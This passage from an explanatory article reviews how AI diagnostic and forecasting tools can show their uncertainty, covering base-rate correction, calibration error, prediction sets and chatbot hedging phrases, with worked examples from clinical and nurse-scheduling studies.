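Counts give the same result. Of 100 patients in the training data with a score of 70%, 70 were ill and 30 were healthy. In the new clinic, ill patients are a tenth as common as in the training data, and healthy patients are 1.9 times as common. The 70 become 7 and the 30 become 57, so 7 of 64 patients with this score are ill.

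The formula assumes that only the proportion of ill patients has changed. If the new clinic's patients come earlier, with smaller tumours, then ill and healthy patients look more alike than in the training data, and the likelihood ratio is wrong as well. A first check is to average the AI's probabilities over several hundred patients. If the average is 20% and only 5% turn out to be ill, the AI is not calibrated for this clinic. An AI can pass this check and still be wrong for some groups, so the clinic should also follow up patients at each level of predicted risk.

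The software should make the correction and show on the screen that the 11% is already corrected. Otherwise, a doctor who knows that the AI came from a hospital with more disease might correct it again.

### When the AI's advice contradicts the base rate

An AI trained on the wrong mix of cases can also give its users a wrong idea of the base rate. In the experiment by von Felten and colleagues, the 46 participants first read that dengue was very rare in Europe, with six locally acquired cases reported. They then judged 60 patients with each of two AIs, one of which was trained on data in which about 90% of cases were dengue. If such an AI gives a patient a 90% probability of dengue, that figure only reflects the share of dengue cases in its training data.

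Advice from the AI trained on balanced data multiplied the odds that participants would choose dengue over a cold by 0.79, while the skewed AI's advice multiplied them by about 1.6. Over the 60 patients, participants with the skewed AI chose dengue increasingly often, even in their first answers, before they saw the AI's advice for that patient. Participants with the balanced AI chose it less often as they went on.

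Von Felten and colleagues describe this as an AI's bias and a human one reinforcing each other, though their tests of it were exploratory. People may instead have been reacting reasonably, since repeated dengue diagnoses from an AI could suggest an outbreak, especially to someone who had read only once, in words, that the disease is rare. The experiment therefore doesn't rule out that a number beside every patient would have worked better. A clinic could show how often the AI has recently suggested each disease next to how often doctors confirmed it, so that doctors can see when the AI's suggestions no longer match confirmed diagnoses.

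### Showing the AI's track record

A track record is also valid only for the mix of cases it comes from. Von Felten and colleagues' skewed AI was right on 95% of its own training data, and the balanced one on 83%. On new data with equal numbers of each disease, the skewed AI was right on 73% of cases and the balanced one on 82%, so a buyer who compared the training figures would have chosen the AI that did worse on the new data.

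Accuracy figures from small samples can also mislead. An AI that is right 70% of the time has about a 15% chance of getting at least 9 of its first 10 cases right. A clinic that displays "90% correct" after the first week could therefore be overstating the accuracy of a mediocre system.

Even an accurate figure may have little effect on decisions. Students in Vicente and Matute's study made fewer errors after reading the AI's error rate, but when He, Buijsman and their co-authors made an accuracy figure easier to understand, people's reliance on the AI did not improve. In a test with taxi routes, people still based their choices on the last outcome, even with accurate rates on screen.

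One reason is that a single accuracy figure is the same for every case. It can make a doctor follow the AI more or less often, but it doesn't help her choose when to follow it. Guo and colleagues found that people's largest loss came from making that choice badly. It is more useful to show accuracy separately for each type of answer the AI gives. At the clinic, 8 of 107 high scores and 891 of 893 low scores are correct, so the doctor has far more reason to trust a low score than a high one.

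The most relevant figure is how often the AI was right in past disagreements with the doctor. Suppose an AI is right on 90% of scans and a doctor on 85%, each scan has two possible answers, and their errors are unrelated. The AI is right and the doctor wrong on 0.9 × 0.15 = 13.5% of scans, and the doctor is right and the AI wrong on 0.1 × 0.85 = 8.5%. When they disagree, the AI is therefore right 61% of the time. This is still a reason to lean towards the AI, but a much weaker one than its overall accuracy of 90% would be. The 61% also depends on the doctor's accuracy, so the clinic needs her record as well as the AI's. A doctor who was right on 95% of scans would be right in most of the disagreements.

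### Choosing the reference class

*Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on explaining the risk of broken bones, recommends statements about "X out of 100 people like you", partly because they name a reference class. But "like you" doesn't specify which similarities count. Suppose 30 in 1,000 women with a family history have cancer, instead of 10 in 1,000, and the AI's detection and false-alarm rates are unchanged. Then 24 of the 1,000 would get a correct alarm and 97 a false one, so a high score would mean a risk of 24 in 121, or 20%, compared with 7% for the whole clinic.

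The narrower class fits the woman better but contains fewer people. Suppose the true cancer rate among women with a family history and a high score is 20%, and the clinic has records of only 20 such women. By chance alone, the share of those 20 with cancer would be below 10% or above 30% about one time in six. A designer who keeps requiring more similarities will end up with a class of two or three patients, too few to estimate the rate reliably.

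If the AI already uses family history to compute its score, healthy women with a family history probably get high scores more often than other healthy women, so the 10% false-alarm rate is too low for them. Combining that rate with the higher base rate would count the family history twice. It is safer to count what happened to women who had both a family history and a high score, if there are enough of them.

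Choosing the reference class also lets the designer influence the decision. A hospital that wants fewer biopsies could compare every patient with the whole clinic, while one that makes money from biopsies could compare her with women who have symptoms. The clinic should set the rule for choosing the class before it sees the cases, print the class in full ("women aged 50 to 59 at this clinic, past five years") and show two classes when they would lead to different decisions.

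### Reference-class forecasting

The same idea applies to estimates of time and cost. Planners usually work from the details of their own project and arrive at a figure that leaves out the delays nobody foresees. Kahneman and Tversky proposed a correction in 1979. The forecaster chooses a class of similar past projects, finds out how they went, makes an intuitive estimate for the present one, and moves it towards the average of the class. How far depends on how well such estimates have predicted results:

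corrected estimate = class average + r × (first estimate − class average)

Here r is the correlation between earlier estimates and actual results, and the formula assumes that the two vary about equally. Suppose an AI estimates that the clinic's move to a new records system will take 6 months, similar moves took 12 months on average, and r is 0.3. The corrected estimate is 12 + 0.3 × (6 − 12), or 10.2 months. It would range from the 12-month average if earlier estimates had been worthless (r = 0) to the AI's 6 months if they had been perfect (r = 1).

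The planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg later developed a version for large building projects that uses the whole spread of past results. If 8 of 10 similar projects exceeded their budgets by no more than 50%, raising the budget by 50% gives the project roughly an 80% chance of staying within the new budget. The weak point is again the choice of comparison projects. Planners who believe their project is special will look for other special projects and prefer successful ones, so someone without a stake in the project should choose the comparison.

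### When the reference figure becomes an anchor

People who are shown a reference figure may repeat it as their answer instead of adjusting it. In their first experiment, Sirota and colleagues told participants that 100 in 10,000 people had a form of diabetes and asked how many of those with a positive test had it. The right answer was 95 in 5,045, or 1.9%. Of the 198 people who read natural frequencies in the standard wording, 70 repeated the base rate of 1%. Their answers were close to the truth only because the test was so poor that a positive result hardly changed the risk. With the clinic's AI, someone who repeated the base rate would estimate 1% when the right answer is 7%.

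This mistake was rare in Gigerenzer and Hoffrage's study, where only about 1% of answers repeated the base rate. Their students had an hour or more per session and had to write down their reasoning, whereas Sirota and colleagues' participants filled in a three-minute online questionnaire. Doctors between patients may be closer to the second group. People who repeat a number may also be confused by the question rather than anchored on the number, and these experiments can't separate these explanations.

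Schulz and colleagues found a similar problem when they asked students what it meant if a person tested positive twice on independent tests. With natural frequencies, only 5% got it right. The most common error, made by 50 of the 329 students, was giving the answer for a single positive test. With odds, 11% were right, because a second test only requires one more multiplication.

A doctor who finds a lump after reading "8 of 107" faces the same task. If such a lump is ten times as common among women with cancer as among healthy women with the same score, the odds of cancer rise from 8:99 to 80:99, and the risk from 7% to 45%. A doctor who stays near 7% could send home a woman with an almost even chance of cancer. The screen could let the doctor enter the lump and then show the new risk in counts, "about 45 of 100 women with a high score and a lump like this", provided that the AI's score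 did not already include the lump.

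## Showing the uncertainty of a prediction

The statement "Of 107 women with a high score, 8 have cancer" describes the whole group, so the clinic's screen would show it beside every high score. But some of those scans look much more suspicious than others, and an AI that outputs probabilities can give each scan its own figure. If the figures are accurate, a doctor can then take more care over a scan marked "70% sure" than over one marked "99% sure".

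### Measuring and correcting calibration

An AI that sorts images into categories usually computes a number between 0 and 1 for each category. These numbers add up to 1, like probabilities, but nothing in the calculation makes them match how often the AI is right, and they are often too high. The skin-cancer AI that Cao and colleagues built for *Designing for Appropriate Reliance* had an average confidence of 88% on the 15 cases in their experiment, but was right on only 12 of them, or 80%.

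To measure calibration, researchers group an AI's past answers by stated confidence and compare each group's average confidence with the share of its answers that were right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error:

expected calibration error = sum over all groups of (group's share of all answers × |average confidence − share right|)

Suppose the clinic checks 100 of its AI's answers. In 60 of them the average confidence was 90%, but only 48 (80%) were right. In the other 40 the average confidence was 60%, and 24 (60%) were right. The expected calibration error is 0.6 × 0.1 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.06. The maximum calibration error is the gap in the worst group, 0.1. Hullman, Wu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* that the expected calibration error also sets a loose upper limit on what people can lose in their decisions by taking the AI's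 confidence at face value.

Both measures are unreliable when there are few cases. If a perfectly calibrated AI gives five answers at 90% confidence, the share of correct answers will differ from 90% by about 12 percentage points on average, because that share can only be 100%, 80%, 60% and so on.

An overconfident AI is fairly easy to correct. One common method, temperature scaling, pulls every probability towards the middle. For a yes-or-no question it works like this:

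corrected odds = original odds^(1/T)

With T = 2, a confidence of 90% (odds of 9) becomes 75% (odds of 3), and 99% becomes 91%. The developer picks the T that fits best on cases with known answers that the AI did not train on. Cao and colleagues tried this and four other methods and chose beta calibration, which fits a more flexible curve. It cut the expected calibration error from 0.11 to 0.06, but part of the improvement may be luck, because they chose the method and measured the improvement on the same 50 images.

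### Telling right answers from wrong ones

An AI that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence has a calibration error of zero but no discrimination, because its confidence is the same for right and wrong answers.

A common measure of discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen right answer has a higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. The AI that always reports 50% scores 0.5, and an AI that gives every right answer a higher confidence than any wrong one scores 1. Cao and colleagues list their AI's original confidence on each of the 15 cases. The 12 right answers and 3 wrong ones make 36 pairs, and the right answer had the higher confidence in 25 of them, counting ties as half, which gives a score of 0.69. Three errors are too few for a precise estimate, but one is worrying because the AI called a cancer benign with 94% confidence.

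Temperature scaling can't fix poor discrimination, because it leaves the answers in the same order of confidence. Poor calibration is easier to fix. An AI that reported 61% for every right answer and 60% for every wrong one would be badly calibrated, but anyone with enough past cases could relabel those figures as 100% and 0%. Improving discrimination usually requires a better AI or more information about each case.

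In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues report an experiment that seems to show how much calibration matters. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, first alone and then with advice from a simulated AI that was right on half of them. The AI labelled each piece of advice as high, medium or low confidence. Accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with "calibrated" confidence and by 2 points on those with "miscalibrated" confidence.

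Fregosi and colleagues called a single piece of advice calibrated if it was right and confident or wrong and unconfident, and miscalibrated otherwise. But calibration is a property of many answers together. If an AI gives ten answers at 80% confidence, two should be wrong. Fregosi and colleagues would call those two miscalibrated, although without them the AI would be underconfident. Their "calibrated" puzzles had perfect discrimination, since high confidence always meant a right answer and low confidence a wrong one. On the "miscalibrated" puzzles, the confidence labels were always misleading. The paper even describes miscalibration as poor "metacognitive sensitivity", psychologists' term for poor discrimination.

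The results from Fregosi and colleagues fit a habit of following confident advice and ignoring the rest. When the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, the odds of switching to the wrong answer were 0.46 times the odds of resisting it if the confidence label was "high", and 0.14 times if it was "low". When the AI was right and the participant had been wrong, the odds of rejecting the advice were about half the odds of accepting it if the label was "high", and about six times the odds if it was "low". Fregosi and colleagues suggest that people may have sensed when the AI's confidence did not match its correctness, but the habit alone explains the main result.

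The 18-point gap is therefore the difference between labels that are always informative and labels that always mislead. Real AIs' labels fall in between. The experiment also had no group that saw the advice without labels, so it can't show whether adding labels helps. Every participant saw the same label on the same puzzle, so some of the gap may come from the puzzles.

### Percentages and frequencies

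Designers can show uncertainty in several forms, and each requires something different from the reader:

| Form | Example | What the reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Percentage | "Benign, 72% sure" | Know what the 72% refers to |
| Frequency | "Of 100 spots that the AI rated like this one, 72 are benign" | Compare two counts |
| Interval | "6 nurses needed, probably between 3 and 9" | Judge the width of the range |
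| Quantile dotplot | 20 dots spread along a scale, each worth 5% | Count the dots beyond a limit |
| Animated outcomes | One possible result after another | Notice how often a limit is passed |
| Prediction set | "Cancer or cyst" | Choose between the members |

A percentage is short and familiar, but people may read "72% sure" as a general impression of strength rather than as how often such answers are right. A frequency, such as "72 out of 100 answers like this are right", makes the meaning explicit by specifying the group of cases.

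Cao and colleagues divided 50 lay people into four groups, which saw the AI's answer without a confidence figure, with its original confidence as a percentage, with the corrected confidence as a percentage, or with the corrected confidence as a frequency. When participants disagreed with the AI, only those who saw frequencies switched to its answer more often when its stated confidence was higher. In the other three groups, the AI's confidence made no detectable difference to how often participants switched. Correcting the percentage may have had little effect because it changed the figure by only 8 points on average.

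Showing the AI's confidence as frequencies also helped when a participant and the AI made the same mistake. Participants who weren't shown the AI's confidence became 13 points more confident in their wrong answer, while those who saw frequencies became 2.5 points less confident. However, the frequency group did not report understanding the AI's confidence better than the other groups did.

None of the displays reduced over-reliance. When the AI was wrong and the participant had been right, people switched to its answer in 44% of cases with no confidence shown, 50% with the original percentage, 61% with the corrected one and 57% with frequencies. Each figure is based on about 20 cases, so these differences could easily be due to chance. The AI's three mistakes had original confidences of 94%, 82% and 64%, so following its confidence would not have protected people from the worst one, a cancer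 that it called benign with 94% confidence. On that case, 86% of participants were right at first and only 46% after seeing the AI's advice.

The frequency display was also oddly worded. At 72% confidence, it stated that the AI would predict 72 out of 100 similar samples to be benign, and that 51 of those 72 would actually be benign. The appendix derives the 51 by multiplying the confidence by itself (0.72 × 0.72 = 0.5184, rounded down to 51 in 100). That would be correct if the AI chose its answer at random each time, calling 72% of identical samples benign and the rest cancer. A real AI gives the same answer whenever the score is the same, so it would call all 100 samples benign and be right for 72 of them.

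A reader who divides 51 by 72 gets roughly the right figure, but one who compares 51 with 100 may think the AI is little better than a coin toss. The display also exaggerates differences in confidence. When confidence rises 13 points, from 72% to 85%, the second count rises 21, from 51 to 72. This exaggeration could be why only the frequency group responded to the AI's confidence, so the experiment is weak evidence for the frequency format itself. A better test would use the sentence in the table above.

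Percentages helped somewhat more in an older experiment. Subramanian, Canfield and colleagues (2023), in *Combining uncertainty information with AI recommendations supports calibration with domain knowledge*, asked 201 people to identify plants and animals in 32 images. Everyone saw an AI's suggestions in order of likelihood, and half also saw a percentage and a coloured bar beside each one. Those who saw the percentages were right 57% of the time, compared with 52% for the others. The two groups' confidence did not differ significantly, so the confidence of those who saw percentages matched their accuracy more closely.

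The AI's first suggestion was right 59% of the time. Participants could therefore have gained those five points by copying it more often, without learning to tell its good suggestions from its bad ones. Subramanian and colleagues did find that people who knew more about the subject were less confident when they saw the percentages, and think this was appropriate.

### Intervals, dots and animations

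When an AI predicts a quantity, such as the number of nurses a ward will need, designers often show a prediction interval, a range that should contain the true value in a stated share of cases. Charts usually show it as a band around the forecast. The interval has to be reliable and also narrow enough to be useful. On a ward with 22 nurses, a range of 0 to 22 would always contain the true value but would be too wide to help anyone plan staffing.

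Rollwagen, Schiller and colleagues (2026), in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Supported Nurse Scheduling*, tested such bands with 12 ward managers or their assistants and four nurses at a hospital. The participants used three versions of a month-long forecast of care demand and staff absences: a plain line, a line with a 95% band, and a line with a band and a view of past forecasts' accuracy. They answered questions such as which days required a schedule change and which had the most uncertain forecast.

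Participants had little trouble finding the days that required action. On a scale from 0 to 1 that penalises both missed days and wrongly named ones, they averaged at least 0.94 with every version. On the questions about uncertainty, they averaged between 0.28 and 0.50. Many looked for where the band was highest instead of where it was widest. Suppose the forecast is 10 nurses for Monday, with a range of 9 to 11, and 6 for Tuesday, with a range of 3 to 9. Monday's band reaches higher, but Tuesday's forecast is more uncertain because its range is three times as wide. People made this mistake even though a note on the screen explained the difference. Rollwagen and colleagues contrast this result with earlier studies in which people understood intervals without any explanation.

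Average confidence in the decisions was 5.00 out of 7 with the plain line and 3.94 with the band, but performance did not improve. Adding the past forecasts brought confidence to 4.44, which was not significantly different from either. Participants always saw that version last, so practice may have contributed.

A planner who becomes less confident in a forecast for next month may just be more realistic. People could answer the questions used to score all three versions by reading the line, so knowing the uncertainty could hardly have improved their scores. But confidence was also unrelated to performance, so there is no sign that the people who became less sure were the ones making mistakes. One participant asked, "what do I do with the uncertainty?" Another suggested using it to plan extra staff for days when absences were hard to predict.

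A quantile dotplot makes that decision easier. The designer divides the forecast into, say, 20 equally likely parts and draws each part as a dot at the number of nurses needed. If six nurses are on the late shift and three dots are at seven or more, the chance of a shortage is 3 in 20, or 15%. If a shortage is nine times as bad as having one nurse too many, the planner should add a nurse whenever the chance of a shortage exceeds 1 in 10, so three dots are enough. With a band, the planner would have to guess the chance that more than six nurses are needed.

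Fernandes and colleagues reported in 2018 that quantile dotplots can improve decisions about public transport. Subramanian and colleagues list that experiment among those in which uncertainty information made people more accurate. Markus, Borowski and Isenhardt (2026) compared traffic lights with decimals in *Communicating Uncertainty in AI-Based Decision Support Systems* and got mixed results, so simpler symbols are not clearly better or worse than numbers.

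An animation shows one possible outcome at a time, and more likely outcomes appear more often. Viewers don't need to know what a band or a dot stands for, since they can watch how often the ward is short of staff. An animation can also show how days are related, which separate bands for each day can't. For example, if flu is going round, absences will probably be high on several days in a row. But watching takes time, and short animations can mislead. If the chance of a shortage is 15%, someone who watches ten outcomes has a 20% chance of seeing no shortage.

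The evidence for animation is thin. The animated icons that Pighin and colleagues tested illustrated a calculation rather than a series of possible outcomes.

### Prediction sets

For a diagnosis, the equivalent of an interval is a prediction set, which lists every answer that is plausible enough. A long list means high uncertainty. The usual way to build a prediction set is conformal prediction, which works with any AI that scores the possible answers.

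Suppose the clinic wants lists that contain the true diagnosis 90% of the time. It takes 99 past patients whose diagnosis is known, notes the probability that the AI assigned to each patient's true diagnosis, and ranks these probabilities from highest to lowest. If the 90th is 20%, the AI will list every diagnosis with a probability of at least 20%. For a lump with probabilities of 50% for cancer, 35% for a cyst and 15% for scar tissue, it lists "cancer or cyst". For a lump with a 92% probability of being a cyst, it lists only "cyst".

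The 90% guarantee holds even if the AI's probabilities are badly calibrated. If the next patient comes from the same population as the 99 earlier patients, the probability the AI gives to her true diagnosis is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to theirs. It therefore has a 90% chance of ranking in the top 90 and reaching the cut-off. The guarantee fails if the population changes, for instance when a new scanner arrives.

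*Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) tested a refined version of this method with 450 people on three tasks. On each task, one group had no help, a second saw the three answers the AI rated most likely, and a third saw a prediction set. The researchers adjusted the sets so that they contained the right answer about as often as the three-item lists did.

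| Task | AI's first answer right | Average length of set | Gain over three-item lists | More accurate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects in photos | 83% | 1.7 | 0.5 | People with sets |
| Emotions in online comments | 67% | 2.5 | 0.4 | AI alone |
| Types of name in a sentence | 91% | 1.8 | 0.7 | AI alone |

All three gains are in standard deviations and were statistically significant. On the emotion task, people were right 59% of the time with sets and 55% with three-item lists. Sets made people faster on only one of the three tasks.

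The advantage was largest when the set had one item. A set of one shows which answer the AI preferred, which the three-item lists did not, so some of the gain may come from that extra information. No group saw the simplest display of confidence, a single answer with a percentage, so the trial doesn't show that sets are better than that. On the emotion task, people who copied the AI's first answer would have been right 67% of the time.

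Hullman and colleagues object that a prediction set doesn't show which of its members are more likely. The list "cancer or cyst" could mean a 75% chance of cancer and a 22% chance of a cyst, or the reverse. A doctor who treats the two as equally likely will put the risk of cancer at about 50%. A doctor who knows that cysts are four times as common as cancers among lumps at the clinic may divide the 90% in that proportion and arrive at 18%. A very cautious doctor will act as if it were cancer. Hullman and colleagues cite a proof that this last approach is best for someone who has only the set and wants to limit the worst outcome, but it isn't best for everyone.

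A set can also leave out an answer that matters. With the 20% cut-off, the set for a lump with a 15% chance of being cancer would omit cancer, although a risk of about 5% can justify calling a patient back. The clinic could use a lower cut-off for dangerous diagnoses, and it should print a calibrated probability beside each diagnosis in the set.

Hullman and colleagues also warn that the guarantee holds on average, not for each patient. If the sets contain the true diagnosis for 95% of 800 easy cases and 70% of 200 hard ones, the average is still 90%. In Cresswell and colleagues' trial, however, a screen showed "There is a 92% probability the answer is one of" above the list of emotions for a particular comment, and readers would naturally apply the 92% to that comment. The AI was also weak on some kinds of object, such as batteries and buckets, and its sets for these objects tended to make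 people less accurate than they were without help.

### Chance and lack of knowledge

An AI can be uncertain for two reasons. Sometimes the outcome varies even among cases that look the same, as when half of all lumps with a certain appearance are cancerous. Researchers call this aleatoric uncertainty, and more data of the same kind won't remove it. In other cases the AI has seen too few similar patients to know how common cancer is among them. This is epistemic uncertainty, which more data can reduce.

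One way to separate the two is to train several AIs for the same task and see whether they agree. For a yes-or-no question, where p is the probability from each AI:

average p × (1 − average p) = average of p × (1 − p) + variance of p

The left side is the total uncertainty. On the right, the first term estimates the part due to chance, and the second, which measures how much the AIs disagree, estimates the part due to lack of knowledge. Suppose four AIs assess two lumps:

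| | Probabilities of cancer | Chance | Lack of knowledge | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First lump | 50%, 50%, 50%, 50% | 0.25 | 0 | 0.25 |
| Second lump | 10%, 10%, 90%, 90% | 0.09 | 0.16 | 0.25 |

The screen would show 50% for both lumps, but the doctor should respond differently to each. For the first, another look at the same scan probably won't help, so she needs a new test such as a biopsy. For the second, a colleague who has seen many such lumps may be able to settle the question from the scan. The method can miss a lack of knowledge, because AIs trained on the same data may all give the same wrong answer.

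What counts as chance also depends on the information the AI is given. A doctor who has felt a lump has information that an AI given only the scan lacks. Hullman and colleagues argue that a calibrated probability can make decisions worse if it leads such a doctor to set aside what she knows. The screen could reduce this risk by listing the information the AI used, for example "based on the scan and age only".

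None of the experiments above showed people the two kinds of uncertainty separately, so we can't tell from them whether doing so improves decisions. There is some demand for separating them. Nine of the 16 participants in the nurse scheduling study wanted more explanation of the forecasts, and one wondered why the system could predict absences exactly on some days and not on others. A short reason, such as "few past patients like this one", might help them more than a second number.

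Even a doctor who fully understands the uncertainty may have no better option than the AI's answer. If the AI is right on 55% of its least confident cases and the doctor, working alone, is right on 40% of them, she should usually still follow it. People and AIs often struggle with the same cases. In the trial by Cresswell and colleagues, people who worked without the AI were also less accurate on the cases where its sets were long. Subramanian and colleagues cite earlier research in which uncertainty information helped people judge when to trust an AI, but made them more accurate only if they knew things that the AI didn't. The clinic can use old scans to compare its doctors' accuracy with the AI's on the cases where the AI was least sure. If the doctors do no better, the clinic should respond to low confidence with another test or a specialist's opinion, since a second look at the same scan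 is unlikely to help.

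## Showing uncertainty in a chatbot's written answer

Suppose the doctor asks a chatbot how to prepare a patient on a blood thinner for a biopsy. The answer may cover when to stop the drug, which blood test to order, when to restart the drug and what to do about bleeding. If it makes ten claims, each with a 95% chance of being right, and the errors are unrelated, the chance that all ten are right is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. If the chatbot printed "60% sure" under the answer, she would know that it may contain an error, but not whether the error concerns the dose or a harmless detail.

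It is also unclear how much text a warning should cover. In *U-Lens*, Mei, Liu and colleagues (2026) asked 12 people to read long answers from a language model and highlight whatever seemed doubtful. The readers highlighted single dates, whole sentences and entire passages, and often hesitated over where to stop. One reader doubted two sentences together because the text said that people had observed an object in 1054 and later said that it was first detected in 1968.

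### Where a confidence value comes from

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. The cheapest confidence value comes from these probabilities. Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026), in *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, calculate it for each word:

uncertainty of a word = 1 − exp(average log probability of its tokens)

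If a drug's name consists of three tokens with probabilities of 90%, 50% and 80%, its uncertainty is 29%, calculated as one minus the geometric mean of the probabilities. But a low probability may only mean that several wordings would do. A model that is equally likely to begin a sentence with "Stop" or "Discontinue" will give each word a probability of 50% at most, even if all its likely answers contain the same advice.

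Another method is to ask the model how sure it is. This also works with models whose developers don't release the word probabilities.

The most expensive method is to ask the same question several times and see whether the answers agree. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, calculate confidence in a sentence this way:

confidence = 1 − share of the new answers that contradict the sentence

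If two of ten new answers contradict the original answer, the confidence is 80%. This method compares the answers' meanings rather than their wording, but a model that has learned something false may repeat it all ten times.

*Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) compared the first two methods in a puzzle game. A person described a puzzle piece, and GPT-4.1, a 2025 model, had to pick it out of 24. It was right 53% of the time. Its average confidence in its choice was 97% when measured by its word probabilities, but 55% when it was asked how likely each piece was. The self-report was therefore much better calibrated, but hardly better at discrimination, scoring 0.65 against 0.64, where 0.5 is chance. Temperature scaling brought the calibration of the word probabilities close to that of the self-report, so a developer with enough past cases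 could use either.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.5 were not clearly better at identifying their own mistakes. Discrimination ranged from 0.55 to 0.66 across the three models. The models reported more uncertainty when the person's description was vague, which is when they made more errors. But when the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50% and the reported uncertainty hardly changed. The models often chose one wrong lookalike instead of dividing their confidence among the candidates. A chatbot that confuses two drugs with similar names might express just as much confidence in its answer.

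This game may have been unusually hard because the models had to read pictures. But *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?* (Duan, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports similar scores for GPT-4o, a 2024 model, on two written quizzes. A confidence measure based on GPT-4o's word probabilities scored 0.54 on general knowledge and 0.66 on science. At 0.66, if the doctor compared a right answer with a wrong one, the wrong one would have the higher confidence about a third of the time.

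### "I'm not sure, but..."

A chatbot can express its uncertainty in words instead of numbers. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested this with 404 people who answered medical questions, some of them with help from a fictional AI search engine. When the engine's answers began with phrases such as "I'm not sure, but...", people agreed with it less and were right more often, apparently because they followed fewer wrong answers. Hedges without "I" had a weaker effect that was not statistically significant.

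Small differences in how a chatbot words its uncertainty can greatly change how often people rely on its answer. *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports that people relied on an answer 4% of the time when it opened with "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% with "I'm pretty sure it's" and 84% with "I'm pretty confident it's". The percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase. The gap between "sure" and "confident" could therefore be partly due to chance, but the gap between 4% and 84% is far too large for chance to explain.

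A hedge that makes people reject an answer helps only if the answer is wrong. Poelitz and colleagues tested this with 210 people, who read recorded conversations from the puzzle game and said whether they would accept the AI's move. One group could see the AI's puzzle board. The others knew which piece the AI had placed only if its message described it.

| AI's message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted |
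|---|---|---|
| Original message | 79% | 78% |
| With a precise description of the piece | 79% | 57% |
| With a description, and a hedge on about half of the wrong moves | 74% | 36% |
| With a description, and a hedge wherever the AI's own uncertainty was high | 60% | 50% |
| Original message, with the AI's board visible | 65% | 30% |

Placing the hedges in the third row required knowing which moves were wrong, so no real system could place them this well. When the hedges followed the AI's own uncertainty, people rejected many more right moves and only a few more wrong ones than they did with the description alone. However, the AI's self-report had a discrimination score of 0.5 on the moves in this experiment, so these hedges were no better than random ones. Hedges from a chatbot whose uncertainty tracked its errors better would do less harm.

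The description helped without any estimate of uncertainty. Someone who had asked for a pink spiral could see the mistake when they read that the AI had placed a blue one. A medical chatbot could likewise restate the patient's drug and dose before giving advice, so that the doctor notices if it has misread the question.

### What "very likely" means

Hedges also fail when the reader and the model attach different probabilities to the same phrase. Duan and colleagues collected 115 phrases from psychological research, with an average of 336 human ratings each. To find out what the phrases were worth when GPT-4o used them, they gave each one a value between 0 and 1 and adjusted the values until they predicted as well as possible which answers were right. These are some of the results for a science quiz:

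| Phrase | Meaning to people | Value when GPT-4o used it |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 90% | 84% |
| Almost certain | 92% | 68% |
| I think | 63% | 71% |
| Very likely | 85% | 36% |
| Likely | 66% | 0% |

A reader would trust "very likely" more than "I think", but on this quiz answers with "I think" were right more often. The exact values are doubtful because several phrases share the same value to three decimal places, and the 0% for "likely" would mean that such answers were never right. GPT-4o may have used some of these phrases too rarely for a reliable estimate.

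If a model used each hedge at a consistent level of confidence, a designer could translate its hedges for readers, even if that level differed from what readers would assume. Liu and Cohan tested this consistency in 13 models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, on 11 sets of questions. For each hedge, they averaged the model's confidence in the sentences that contained it, measuring confidence by the agreement among repeated answers. For GPT-5, this average differed from the model's confidence in new sentences by 0.11 when the questions came from the same set and by 0.26 when they came from a different one. A translation table made from history questions would therefore be unreliable for medical questions.

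Gemini 3.1 Pro seemed more stable, with errors of 0.08 and 0.12, but these were small because its hedges all stood for nearly the same level of confidence. For many models, the most consistent signal was whether a sentence contained any hedge. With Gemini 2.5 Flash, the order of the phrases from least to most confident was similar across question sets, with an average correlation of 0.86. Without the unhedged sentences, the correlation fell to 0.39.

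The clinic could avoid much of this problem by limiting its chatbot to two or three phrases for uncertainty. The clinic could then test the chatbot on questions from its own doctors, measure how often answers with each phrase were right, and print the result beside the phrase, for example "likely (right in 70 of 100 such answers)". It would have to repeat the test whenever it changed the model.

### Marking words, steps or whole answers

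More detailed information about uncertainty does not necessarily make people more careful. Villavicencio and colleagues gave 192 people eight hard medical questions with answers from GPT-4o-mini, half of which were wrong. Participants answered each question yes or no, and could first open the links in the AI's text or search the web. One group saw no information about uncertainty. The other groups saw either uncertain words shaded in red, a diagram with an uncertainty figure for each step of the reasoning, or a single bar showing the uncertainty of the whole answer.

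| What people saw | Agreed with right answers | Agreed with wrong answers | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty | 83% | 52% | 66% |
| Words | 89% | 57% | 65% |
| Reasoning steps | 82% | 52% | 65% |
| Whole answer | 77% | 55% | 62% |

Marking single words raised overall agreement with the AI from 67% to 73%. Agreement rose by about six points for both right and wrong answers, so people trusted the AI more but got no better at spotting its errors. Perhaps the many unmarked words looked safe by comparison. None of the differences in accuracy were statistically significant.

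The diagram of reasoning steps did not change how often people agreed with the AI, but it made them check other sources less often. On a given question, an estimated 32% of those who saw the diagram opened a link, compared with 56% of those shown no uncertainty information, and 25% searched the web, compared with 34%. One participant explained that the AI tool had already summarised the key information. Villavicencio and colleagues suggest that the diagram may have been clear enough for people to judge reliability without other sources, but if so, they judged it no better than the people who checked more.

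The diagram seems to have reduced checking overall while directing more of it to the AI's errors. People with the diagram searched the web on 34% of the questions that the AI got wrong and 16% of those it got right. Without uncertainty information, these two rates did not differ significantly. People who saw the diagram or the bar were also less confident in their final answers, which was reasonable given how many were wrong.

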